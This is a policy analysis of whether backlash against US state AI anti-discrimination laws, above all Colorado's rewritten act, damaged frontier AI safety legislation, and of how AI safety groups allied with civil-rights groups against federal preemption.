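Blame by association means that a frontier bill does worse because the discrimination law exists. If this is happening, we should expect the damage to appear after May 2024 and be worst in Colorado, and opponents of frontier bills to bring up the discrimination law. The same lobbyists oppose both, but this is weak evidence because a trade group like TechNet would probably have fought each of them anyway. A frontier bill that fails in a state with no broad discrimination law points to independent opposition. Advocates also need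 to know whether the people who link the two kinds of bill care who endorsed them, because if they don't, a letter from a safety group won't change their minds.

| When | Discrimination rules | Frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Colorado enacts SB 24-205 | |
| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | Virginia's governor vetoes HB 2094 | |
| May 2025 | Colorado fails to amend its act | Colorado's whistleblower bill dies |
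| June 2025 | Texas enacts HB 149, a much narrower bill than HB 1709 | |
| August–September 2025 | Colorado delays its act; California's AB 1018 stalls | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws that names Colorado's | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| Early 2026 | | Utah's frontier bill fails |
| May 2026 | Colorado repeals and replaces its act | |
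| Mid-2026 | Connecticut enacts a light rule on hiring tools | Connecticut protects frontier whistleblowers; Illinois enacts a frontier law |

Since the summer of 2025, states have mostly been weakening discrimination rules while enacting frontier rules. This suggests that backlash against discrimination laws has not had a strong effect on frontier laws, but the dates alone can't rule out a weaker one.

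### Colorado rewrites its act

The backlash in Colorado began before the bill passed. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on identical bills. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto the Connecticut version. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that Governor Polis's administration was among those urging Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Rodriguez went ahead alone, and half a dozen House Democrats voted against the bill. Polis signed it but warned of a "complex compliance regime." Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the governor's signing statement sounded more like a veto, and a "cautionary tale for other states."

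Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser almost immediately signed a letter promising to revise the law, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), but the revision took two years. Rodriguez introduced an amending bill in the spring of 2025 and reportedly killed it a week later, the same day as a letter requesting more time, which the National Law Review quotes. Polis called a special session that August. The sponsors told colleagues they had a deal, but it collapsed within days after business and technology leaders objected to a clause on liability, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Legislators then settled for delaying the act.

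Polis next convened a working group of businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies, which released a draft in March 2026. Rodriguez introduced it, with one significant change, as SB 26-189. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, all in less than two weeks. Polis signed it on May 14.

The new law removes most of the requirements that made the old one expensive. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what was removed: the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The trucking company in Denver no longer has to examine whether its hiring tool marks down older applicants. It must still tell applicants that it uses the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan,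 2026). If the company rejects the dispatcher, it must explain the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. She can correct factual errors in her data, but not the score itself, and can ask for a human to reconsider.

A few provisions are tougher than before. The law applies to organizations of any size and covers simple scoring software as well as AI. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that the vendor and the employer divide liability under existing discrimination law according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Companies get 60 days to fix most violations, a right that expires in 2030.

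In Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), Rodriguez blamed the old law's end on technology companies' spending. He also pointed to President Trump's decision to change the direction of federal policy. As the law's sponsor, Rodriguez has a reason to blame rich opponents, and Polis had doubts about the law from the start, when Joe Biden was still president. But industry did kill the August deal, and the federal government did attack the law.

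The lawsuit probably had little effect on the contents of the rewrite, because Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, after the working group had published its draft. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24, and three days later the judge froze the case and barred Weiser from enforcing the law. Arnold & Porter attribute the freeze to the law's coming replacement, not to the strength of xAI's arguments.

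The freeze also covers the new law. According to Klamann's *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*, the rewrite appears to make the suit moot, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Under the judge's order, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Weiser can't pursue anyone for violations that occur before the judge rules on that request or in the two weeks after the ruling.

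Those rules are nearly finished. Weiser's office published a draft on August 11 and held a hearing on October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft kept the start date of January 1, 2027, and Weiser said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve more months on behalf of the US Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Two and a half years after Polis signed the first law, no Colorado company has had to comply with either version.

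Colorado is strong evidence that broad discrimination laws provoke backlash, but critics objected to the law's costs and, in Washington, to its treatment of race and sex. The backlash had no visible connection to catastrophic risk. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* reports that the law grew out of a group of about 30 state lawmakers organized by the Future of Privacy Forum. The Colorado Sun's account of the final deal quotes a technology association and a coalition of labor and consumer groups but mentions no AI safety organization. A safety group could have asked Polis for a veto in 2024, but he had already turned down larger organizations that asked for one.

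Colorado's legislators did not turn against AI rules in general, either. In the same session they passed a chatbot law that requires companies to estimate users' ages, protect minors and have procedures for users who mention suicide. Weiser is writing the rules for that law together with those for SB 26-189.

### The frontier bill that had to wait its turn

The closest case to blame by association also happened in Colorado. In February 2025, state representatives Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, and Matt Soper, a Republican, introduced HB 25-1212, which would have protected employees of frontier AI companies who reported a substantial risk to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. The bill covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in a year and $20 million on a single model, and The Sum & Substance's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special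 protections in Colorado* put the number of companies affected at about ten.

If association with a discrimination law hurts any frontier bill, it should have hurt this one. Rutinel had co-sponsored the discrimination act the year before, and a task force was still trying to fix it. TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which both had seats on the task force, asked legislators to let it finish before adding more rules.

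The bill passed the House Judiciary Committee 7 to 3 on March 4, 2025, but never reached a full House vote. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the House postponed debate in March, April and on May 5, when it rescheduled it for May 9. The session ended on May 7, and Rodriguez's attempt to amend the discrimination act failed the same week.

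The cause is hard to determine because, without a floor vote, most members never had to explain their positions. The unfinished discrimination act probably left legislators with less time and patience for the whistleblower bill. But opponents also objected to the bill itself, which would have let employees sue for punitive damages and required developers to send monthly updates to anyone who reported a risk. Polis's administration argued that companies would move highly paid jobs to other states. Cecelia Espinosa, the only Democrat who voted no in committee, worried that Colorado would lose a major employer and the benefits of being a federal hub for quantum computing. None of these objections depends on the discrimination act. Polis had the same fear about both bills, but that is different from disliking one because of the other.

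The discrimination act may well have contributed, then, by taking up legislators' time. They would still have been short of time if a safety group had denounced SB 24-205. A safety group might have helped by working with the task force to finish the repairs sooner, which it could have done without endorsing the act.

Opposing the discrimination act might even have reduced support for the whistleblower bill, HB 25-1212. The ACLU of Colorado, which had signed the coalition letter defending the act, registered in favor of the bill on March 13, and the teachers' union AFT Colorado did so on March 24, according to FastDemocracy's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Neither group had an obvious stake in what happens inside a frontier lab, and the ACLU might not have supported the bill if the bill's natural allies had spent the previous spring attacking the discrimination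 act.

### Texas, where the blame ran the other way

No company ever had to comply with Capriglione's HB 1709, but conservative groups organized against it while it was still a draft. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, 24 people from groups such as Americans for Tax Reform and the Competitive Enterprise Institute told legislators that the draft followed the example of California and Colorado. They cited Polis's reservations as a warning, argued that compliance costs would favor big technology companies over small ones, and called the approach a "blue-state model." They did not mention SB 1047, catastrophic risk or safety advocates.

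In March 2025 Capriglione replaced the bill with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. HB 149 dropped the general duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies. A business now breaks the discrimination rule only if it develops or uses an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results aren't enough to prove intent. The law kept an AI council but removed its power to write binding rules.

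Some readers of Ball's newsletter did connect HB 1709 to AI safety. One described it as one of many state attempts to "regulate safety" into AI systems, although it was mainly about discrimination. In the comments, the question about safety insiders started an argument about SB 1047. One person said Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been heavily involved in that bill. Another called this "flat out wrong" and pointed out that the center's separate advocacy arm was only one of several co-sponsors.

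These readers were suspicious of a discrimination bill because they remembered a frontier bill, which is the reverse of what blame by association predicts. A handful of comments on one newsletter, from people who follow AI policy more closely than most legislators do, is weak evidence of opinion in Austin. But the comments suggest that SB 1047 had given safety advocates a reputation for writing sweeping AI laws, and that others could then attribute such a law to them even if they had nothing to do with it.

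A safety group could have corrected that kind of mistake without opposing HB 1709, by saying that it hadn't written the bill and took no position on it. The critics who influenced the bill wouldn't have cared. One of Ball's readers sent his analysis to the office of state senator Lois Kolkhorst, whose staff replied that she appreciated it and would consider it. The reply was courteous, but it was about what the bill would do, as was the coalition's letter. Cost and party identity explain the narrowing of HB 1709 better than any link to AI safety.

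### Washington's favorite example

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, names only one state AI law, Colorado's, which it says may force AI models to give false results. A leaked draft had criticized SB 53, but the White House removed that criticism before Trump signed the order. Officials could easily have used the order to discredit the frontier laws by associating them with Colorado's, but they didn't.

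The order still threatens frontier laws by other means. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information. It also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure, so the administration would have this objection to them even if Colorado had never passed its AI discrimination law.

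The Justice Department had never intervened in a case against state AI regulation before it joined xAI's suit, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the move to the executive order and to a legislative framework that the White House released in March 2026. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because a company trying to avoid disparate impact has to adjust its system by race and sex, and because the act exempted efforts to increase diversity. Neither argument could apply to SB 53, which doesn't mention protected groups.

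xAI's own claims could travel further. It also sued under the First Amendment and under the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden business across state lines. A court that accepted either argument might give frontier developers a precedent for attacking the safety frameworks that California makes them publish. The judge hasn't ruled on any of xAI's claims, and the new Colorado law may remove the grounds for some of them. If a harmful precedent did emerge, however, it would apply to frontier laws no matter what safety groups had said about Colorado's.

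In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission continued the attack on Colorado by proposing a policy statement under which even SB 26-189 might conflict with federal law, because its liability rules could pressure developers to alter their models' answers. Arnold & Porter describes the commission's argument as one about ideological bias in those answers. A law that requires a lab to publish its plans for preventing a catastrophe creates no such pressure, but the commission also complained more generally about a patchwork of state laws.

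The best evidence that Colorado's law endangered frontier laws is Polis's support for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. EPIC reports that he backed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, when Colorado still could not agree on how to fix its law, while 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it. It would have blocked state frontier laws as well as discrimination laws. Colorado's law helped lead Polis, a Democrat, to support the moratorium, though he might have done so anyway because he generally dislikes state-by-state rules.

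Even then, the backlash threatened frontier laws because Colorado's SB 24-205 had passed, not because of anyone's opinion of it. A moratorium covers laws by subject, so a safety group that had fought the act would still have lost the frontier laws it supported. Only stopping the act would have denied the preemption campaign its favorite example, and industry lobbyists with far more money had failed to do that in 2024.

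Congress has not consistently treated discrimination laws and frontier laws alike. The Great American AI Act, for instance, evidently treats the strongest state frontier rules as worth keeping.

### The frontier laws that passed anyway

The first big defeat for a frontier bill after Colorado's act was Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024, four months later. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill looked only at a model's size and cost and ignored whether people were using it in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, which are the uses that discrimination bills like Colorado's focus on. He did not express concern about repeating Colorado's mistake.

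A year later Newsom signed SB 53, five weeks after Colorado legislators used a special session to delay their discrimination law. California's legislature had let AB 1018 stall that same month, so members unsure about regulating ordinary employers could still vote for rules on frontier developers. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, having first negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. This was a real loss for safety advocates, but it followed California's model and had no obvious connection to Colorado's. Illinois enacted its law less than two months after Colorado dropped its requirement for impact assessments.

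Connecticut is a harder test because its legislators put both kinds of rule in one act. Its 2026 law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and also covers chatbots, labels for AI-made media, and hiring. The whistleblower clause passed alongside the discrimination provisions, but those were much lighter than the ones in the bill the governor had threatened to veto in 2024. An employer can't defend itself by blaming its software, but a court can give it credit for having tested that software for bias. The law imposes no general duty to write impact assessments. So a frontier clause can survive next to a discrimination rule, at least when the rule puts little burden on employers.

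Counting outcomes doesn't establish that the association loss is small, as an invented example shows. Suppose each frontier bill would have had an 80% chance of passing without association, and association cuts this by 31 points, the loss at which opposing became the best stance in the earlier worked example. Three bills would then all pass about 51% of the time without association and 12% of the time with it, so the passes in California, New York and Illinois look like good evidence against a large loss. But adding the failures in Colorado and Utah reverses the result, because three passes followed by two failures would happen about 2% of the time without association and 3% with it.

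The reasons people gave are more informative than the count. In California and New York, the frontier bills ran into trouble because of frontier developers and the governors' views about those bills, and all three states acted when Colorado's difficulties were already well known. Opposition unrelated to discrimination laws explains the veto and the weaker fines. Neither that opposition nor association with discrimination bills was strong enough to stop the laws. No dedicated safety group opposed AB 1018, so SB 53's passage did not depend on such groups publicly opposing a discrimination bill.

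Colorado's SB 24-205 and California's SB 53 required similar paperwork, but only Colorado's legislators retreated, probably because their act applied to many more organizations. Most of the few companies that SB 53 covers also had safety policies already.

### Utah and the Bores race

Utah is the clearest case of opposition to a frontier bill that arose independently of backlash against discrimination laws. The state has no broad discrimination law, and in 2025 its legislators narrowed their existing AI act, which had dealt mainly with disclosure. The conservative groups that attacked the Texas draft recommended Utah's light-touch approach as the alternative. When Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a frontier bill in 2026, opposition to it could hardly have come from local resentment of a law like Colorado's.

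A Utah bill combined transparency requirements for frontier developers with whistleblower protections. The White House reportedly told Utah legislators that it opposed the bill and didn't think amendments could fix it. The bill did not become law, even though it had a Republican sponsor, Republicans controlled the legislature, and it had nothing to do with hiring or lending.

Colorado's law may have contributed to the White House's general hostility to state AI laws, but the same officials had also objected to SB 53 because of its disclosure requirements, and Fiefia's bill was about disclosures. A record of fighting discrimination bills wouldn't have helped either, because the White House objected to a state regulating frontier developers, and a safety group can't give up on such regulation.

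Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier law, in the New York State Assembly. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, Leading the Future made him its first major target because of the law. Public First, a rival network that favors AI safety, spent heavily to help him.

It isn't clear how much the attacks contributed to Bores's loss to the favorite, and Leicht notes that the fight also made Bores better known. He thinks the more serious harm was to other politicians. Congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, and some candidates have refused to discuss it, because either side's money can turn a local race into a fight over AI. If he is right, frontier safety already suffers from guilt by association, but the association politicians are avoiding is with a spending war between two camps that both care about frontier AI.

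Safety advocates could have affected this outcome more than any of the others, by spending less or by spreading their money over races where it was less likely to attract a response. Changing their stance on discrimination bills would not have affected it, because Leading the Future would have opposed the sponsor of the RAISE Act regardless of his supporters' views on those bills.

### Europe's delay

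The EU put both kinds of rule into a single law, the AI Act of 2024, so companies that resented one part could easily have defeated the other as well. The act treats AI used in hiring, credit and similar decisions as high-risk and imposes duties much like those Colorado later adopted. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group.

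In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act. The European Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August. In November the Commission proposed delaying parts of the act in a package called the digital omnibus. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, due in August 2026, could wait until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery could wait until August 2028. The main delay did not apply to the safety duties on the most powerful models. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those later dates.

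The Commission's stated reason was that companies were supposed to show they met the high-risk rules by following technical standards, and the bodies writing those standards were late. Frontier developers instead had a code of practice to follow, which was finished in July 2025. Pressure from business surely played a part too, and it was strongest where the act covered the most companies.

So the frontier rules did not fall with the high-risk rules, even though both were in the same act. A European safety group would have gained little by campaigning against the high-risk rules, because officials could already see which part of the act was causing the trouble. The campaign might have done some harm, since reopening the act to remove those rules would have given frontier developers another chance to ask for changes to the frontier rules.

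## What alliance with civil-rights and consumer groups has delivered

Association with discrimination laws seems to have done frontier AI bills little harm so far, so whether safety advocates should distance themselves from those laws depends largely on how much their allies help them. The best evidence on this comes from Congress. In 2025, safety groups joined civil-rights, consumer, labor and child-safety groups in opposing a ban on state AI laws. They joined them again in 2026 to oppose the Great American AI Act, although that bill included much of what the safety groups wanted.

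### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters of AI discrimination laws and supporters of frontier AI laws therefore had the same reason to oppose the ban.

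Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that the House and Senate versions would both block frontier bills such as New York's RAISE Act, and much else. The group also helped Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition organize a letter from state legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The first signers were Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, and Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican whom Trump had praised a month earlier for his work on the Take It Down Act, a law against posting sexual images without consent. Demand Progress, a progressive group that works with unions, consumer organizations and civil-rights groups, led its own campaign.

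Safety groups mostly talked about their partners' issues. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Encode warned about deepfake pornography and scams aimed at older people, and mentioned other emerging risks only in general terms.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he was going to lose. The outcome depended on a few Republicans, because the package needed only a simple majority and their party held 53 seats. If every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans could defeat it.

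Those Republicans were hearing objections to the ban from their own party, including seventeen governors who had asked congressional leaders to drop it. Forty attorneys general from both parties had also opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, first negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children and artists. She then abandoned the compromise and helped lead the effort to remove the ban.

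Civil-rights groups probably had little influence on senators like Blackburn. Child-safety groups and Republican state officials had much more. The safety groups' most useful contribution was likely the letter with Guffey's name at the top. The ban might well have failed without them.

The broad alliance may have mattered more the second time, when congressional Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill on November 20, 2025 (Bullock, 2025). That bill needs sixty votes in the Senate, so it needs support from some Democrats, who listen to unions and civil-rights groups. The text released on December 7 did not include preemption. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 organizations later credited the omission to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public.

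Safety groups gained a lot from the July vote, whoever deserves the credit for it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws that the House version would have made unenforceable. The groups gave up little in return. They put in staff time and talked about scams, but their partners worked with them even though they had not endorsed California's discrimination bills.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

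The alliance found it harder to agree on the Great American AI Act than on the ban, because the act offered safety groups a gain but their partners very little.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws. According to Bullock, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed because of the unprecedented cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On June 4, they and two more members from each party released a discussion draft, a text shared for comment before it is introduced as a bill.

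The draft started from the main duties SB 53 already imposed on the largest developers, including the published risk framework and incident reports, and added independent audits. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license auditors, and every large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Developers would have a year after enactment to arrange the first audit and would need another every six months. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the rules. CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman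 Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Bullock, who studies AI law and is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, gives two examples of what the federal draft could have added to state law. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in cursory terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard. In Illinois, developers pay the auditors who inspect them, so auditors may compete to be the most lenient. The draft would have allowed such auditors to lose their licenses.

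He also found that the draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. It also protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but legal training run could still lose her job. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both problems.

In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It would have left in place state laws on the deployment or use of AI, product-liability claims, and general laws on matters such as civil rights, labor and privacy. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and preempt California's law on training-data summaries and part of its law on watermarks. Roll Call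 pointed out that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The safety groups' own laws were therefore the ones most clearly at risk. The federal versions would have been stronger on audits but weaker in some other respects. For example, the draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation.

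### Whether Colorado's law would have survived

Opponents argued that the draft also threatened civil-rights protections. Colorado had replaced its discrimination act three weeks before the draft appeared, so both the old law and the new one are useful tests of that claim.

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted the new law, SB 26-189. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, published in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that he overlooked the word "model." The draft defined an AI model as a set of parameter values or weights that a machine has learned from data. An AI system is the product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The "developers" Colorado regulates are mostly companies that build such products, and the draft would have counted much of their work as deployment.

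The trucking company in Denver illustrates the difference. The table shows how the draft's wording would apply to Colorado's main duties, and the last column estimates how courts would probably have ruled.

| Colorado duty | Who owes it | Likely result under the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, reasons, correction of data and human review | Trucking company | Survives, because it concerns use |
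| Impact assessments and risk program (2024 act) | Trucking company | Survives, because it concerns use |
| Documents for buyers about training data and bias tests (2024 act) | Vendor | Probably survives, because it applies when the vendor offers the tool |
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination (2024 act) | Vendor | Open to challenge if only retraining the model would satisfy it |
| Liability under existing discrimination law, divided by fault (2026 law) | Both | Probably survives, because the draft exempts general civil-rights law |

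The newsletter's reading is better for most of Colorado's law, but it understates how many companies develop models. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but a vendor with thirty employees can train a model that ranks job applications, and the draft's definition covers small models too. That vendor could have argued that a state had no power to regulate how it trained its model. Out of Control accepts that some California privacy rules on training automated decision tools would probably have been invalidated.

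Demand Progress and its co-signers expected AI companies to claim that almost any state rule regulates development, and worried that an attorney general with a small budget might give up before a court decided. Future of Privacy Forum, which took no side, agrees that many state laws mix duties on development and deployment and that the boundary would be hard to draw. So the draft would have created some legal risk for discrimination laws but would not have eliminated them. By then Colorado had itself repealed the duties that best protected the dispatcher.

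### The campaign against Trahan

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worked with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode, the youth group Design It for Us and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible to start a Massachusetts petition against preemption of state AI laws. The petition drew more than 4,000 signatures, according to MacKenzie, in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption of State AI Laws*. On Monday, June 1, three days before Trahan and Obernolte released their draft, ARI launched ads titled "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights" that asked voters in Trahan's district to call her office.

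Leicht faults the ads for leaving out the draft's safety merits. The timing partly excuses that omission, but it also means that the group had committed itself to a public fight with Trahan before it could weigh the published draft's audits against its preemption clause.

It kept the same position after the release. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake." MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI Act Preemption Proposal* reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states then signed a letter against the draft.

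In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that only the company that trains a model can make it safe, so a state that can't regulate development can't address the cause of a harm. The group says that it would not reject a federal framework just for being modest, but that the Act contained no substantive safety requirements and would stop states from doing better. It lists five kinds of law at stake, with frontier risk last, after civil rights, labor, children and artists.

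The group overstates its civil-rights case when it claims that nobody can fix algorithmic discrimination in the finished application. The trucking company could ignore the tool's rankings or stop using it, and the vendor could often adjust the scores without retraining anything. The group's argument about evidence is stronger, because training records may explain why a tool marks down older applicants, and only the developer has them.

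The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, was less critical of the draft. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control and defended the audits when NetChoice, a tech-industry group, attacked them. He still opposed the draft because he thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." He cited child safety and consumer law as areas where states offered better protections, although Trahan's office said most such laws would survive. His organization also signed the Demand Progress letter.

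### Whether the alliance sank a safety gain

Leicht thinks the safety groups rejected real safety gains partly because they expected a better deal if they waited, and partly because they had tied themselves to partners who would never have accepted the trade. In his view, the alliance was good at blocking bills but could not agree on what to pass.

The alliance can't have hurt safety advocates much in this case, because the draft had so many other opponents. The White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter," and the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). Many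 observers doubted it would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Leicht himself says it was in all likelihood never going to pass.

Safety groups probably wouldn't have supported the draft even without allies to please. Bullock has no labor or child-safety coalition to please, and he still judged it harmful on balance. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or go neutral if its federal frontier rules clearly replaced only state frontier rules. If he's right, the breadth of the preemption clause was the main obstacle to their support.

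A one-to-one version would have tested the alliance properly, because it would have left the partners' laws in place. The Demand Progress letter leaves a little room for such a version. Its signers told Congress not to displace state laws until it offered "far stronger protections" in each area affected, and strong enough frontier rules could meet that condition. But the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the country's main civil-rights coalition, objected to what the draft omitted. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs its technology center, in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Narrowing the preemption clause would not have met that objection. Leicht is probably right, at least about the Leadership Conference, that some allies would never accept a bill confined to frontier safety.

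The attack ads over Trahan's compromise did not discourage her, but he worries more about their effect on the next politician who considers one. Any such effect would be hard to detect, because politicians don't announce the bills they decide not to write.

### From the FRONTIER Act to December 2026

On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. If the bill overrides only state frontier laws, or no state laws, it is close to what Bullock said most safety groups could accept.

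Another offer came from Anthropic, a company that the rules would bind. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

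This time advocates could object on frontier grounds alone. The June draft had already included a proposal for licensed auditors, so they could compare Anthropic's version with something better. That supports the decision to wait, and also shows that the draft they had fought gave them a useful benchmark.

The terms had improved again by December, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) writes that the FRONTIER Act's safety and transparency rules once seemed the most a Republican Congress would allow and are now the minimum. She is updating the bill to place independent evaluators inside the largest labs, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model. Six months after proposing to preempt state laws herself, she describes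 the 2025 ban as a near disaster and the state frontier laws as a blueprint.

By waiting, the safety groups have gained a stronger bill than the June draft, and the states were free to act in the meantime. Illinois enacted its audit law in July, and Trahan reports that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. But Congress has passed nothing, and any bill still needs sixty votes in the Senate and a signature from a president whose administration has resisted strict rules. If Congress had passed the June draft over the summer, developers would have had to arrange their first audits by mid-2027. People who expect AI to outperform the best human researchers that year have reason to consider the delay a serious drawback.

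The alliance explains only part of the improvement. The election and the alarm over Mythos changed what Congress would consider, and neither had anything to do with civil-rights groups. The partners objected to preemption loudly enough to make a quick deal unattractive, first to Trahan's colleagues and eventually, it seems, to Trahan.

### Whether allies defend frontier rules

According to the junior-partner objection, allies won't spend effort on a frontier rule, even if they help block a bad bill. Colorado's 2024 bill, SB 24-205, seems at first to confirm this. As introduced, it had a section requiring developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document how they trained and tested the models. Legislators dropped that section during the four weeks before passage and kept the rules on consequential decisions. The labor, consumer and civil-rights coalition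 that defended the act kept asking for changes to strengthen the part it cared about.

However, this is weak evidence that the coalition was disloyal. The section dealt with paperwork and would not have required anyone to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. No dedicated safety group had signed the coalition's letter, so the coalition had no partner to let down. The episode mainly shows that a clause with no committed sponsor is easy to cut from a bill about something else.

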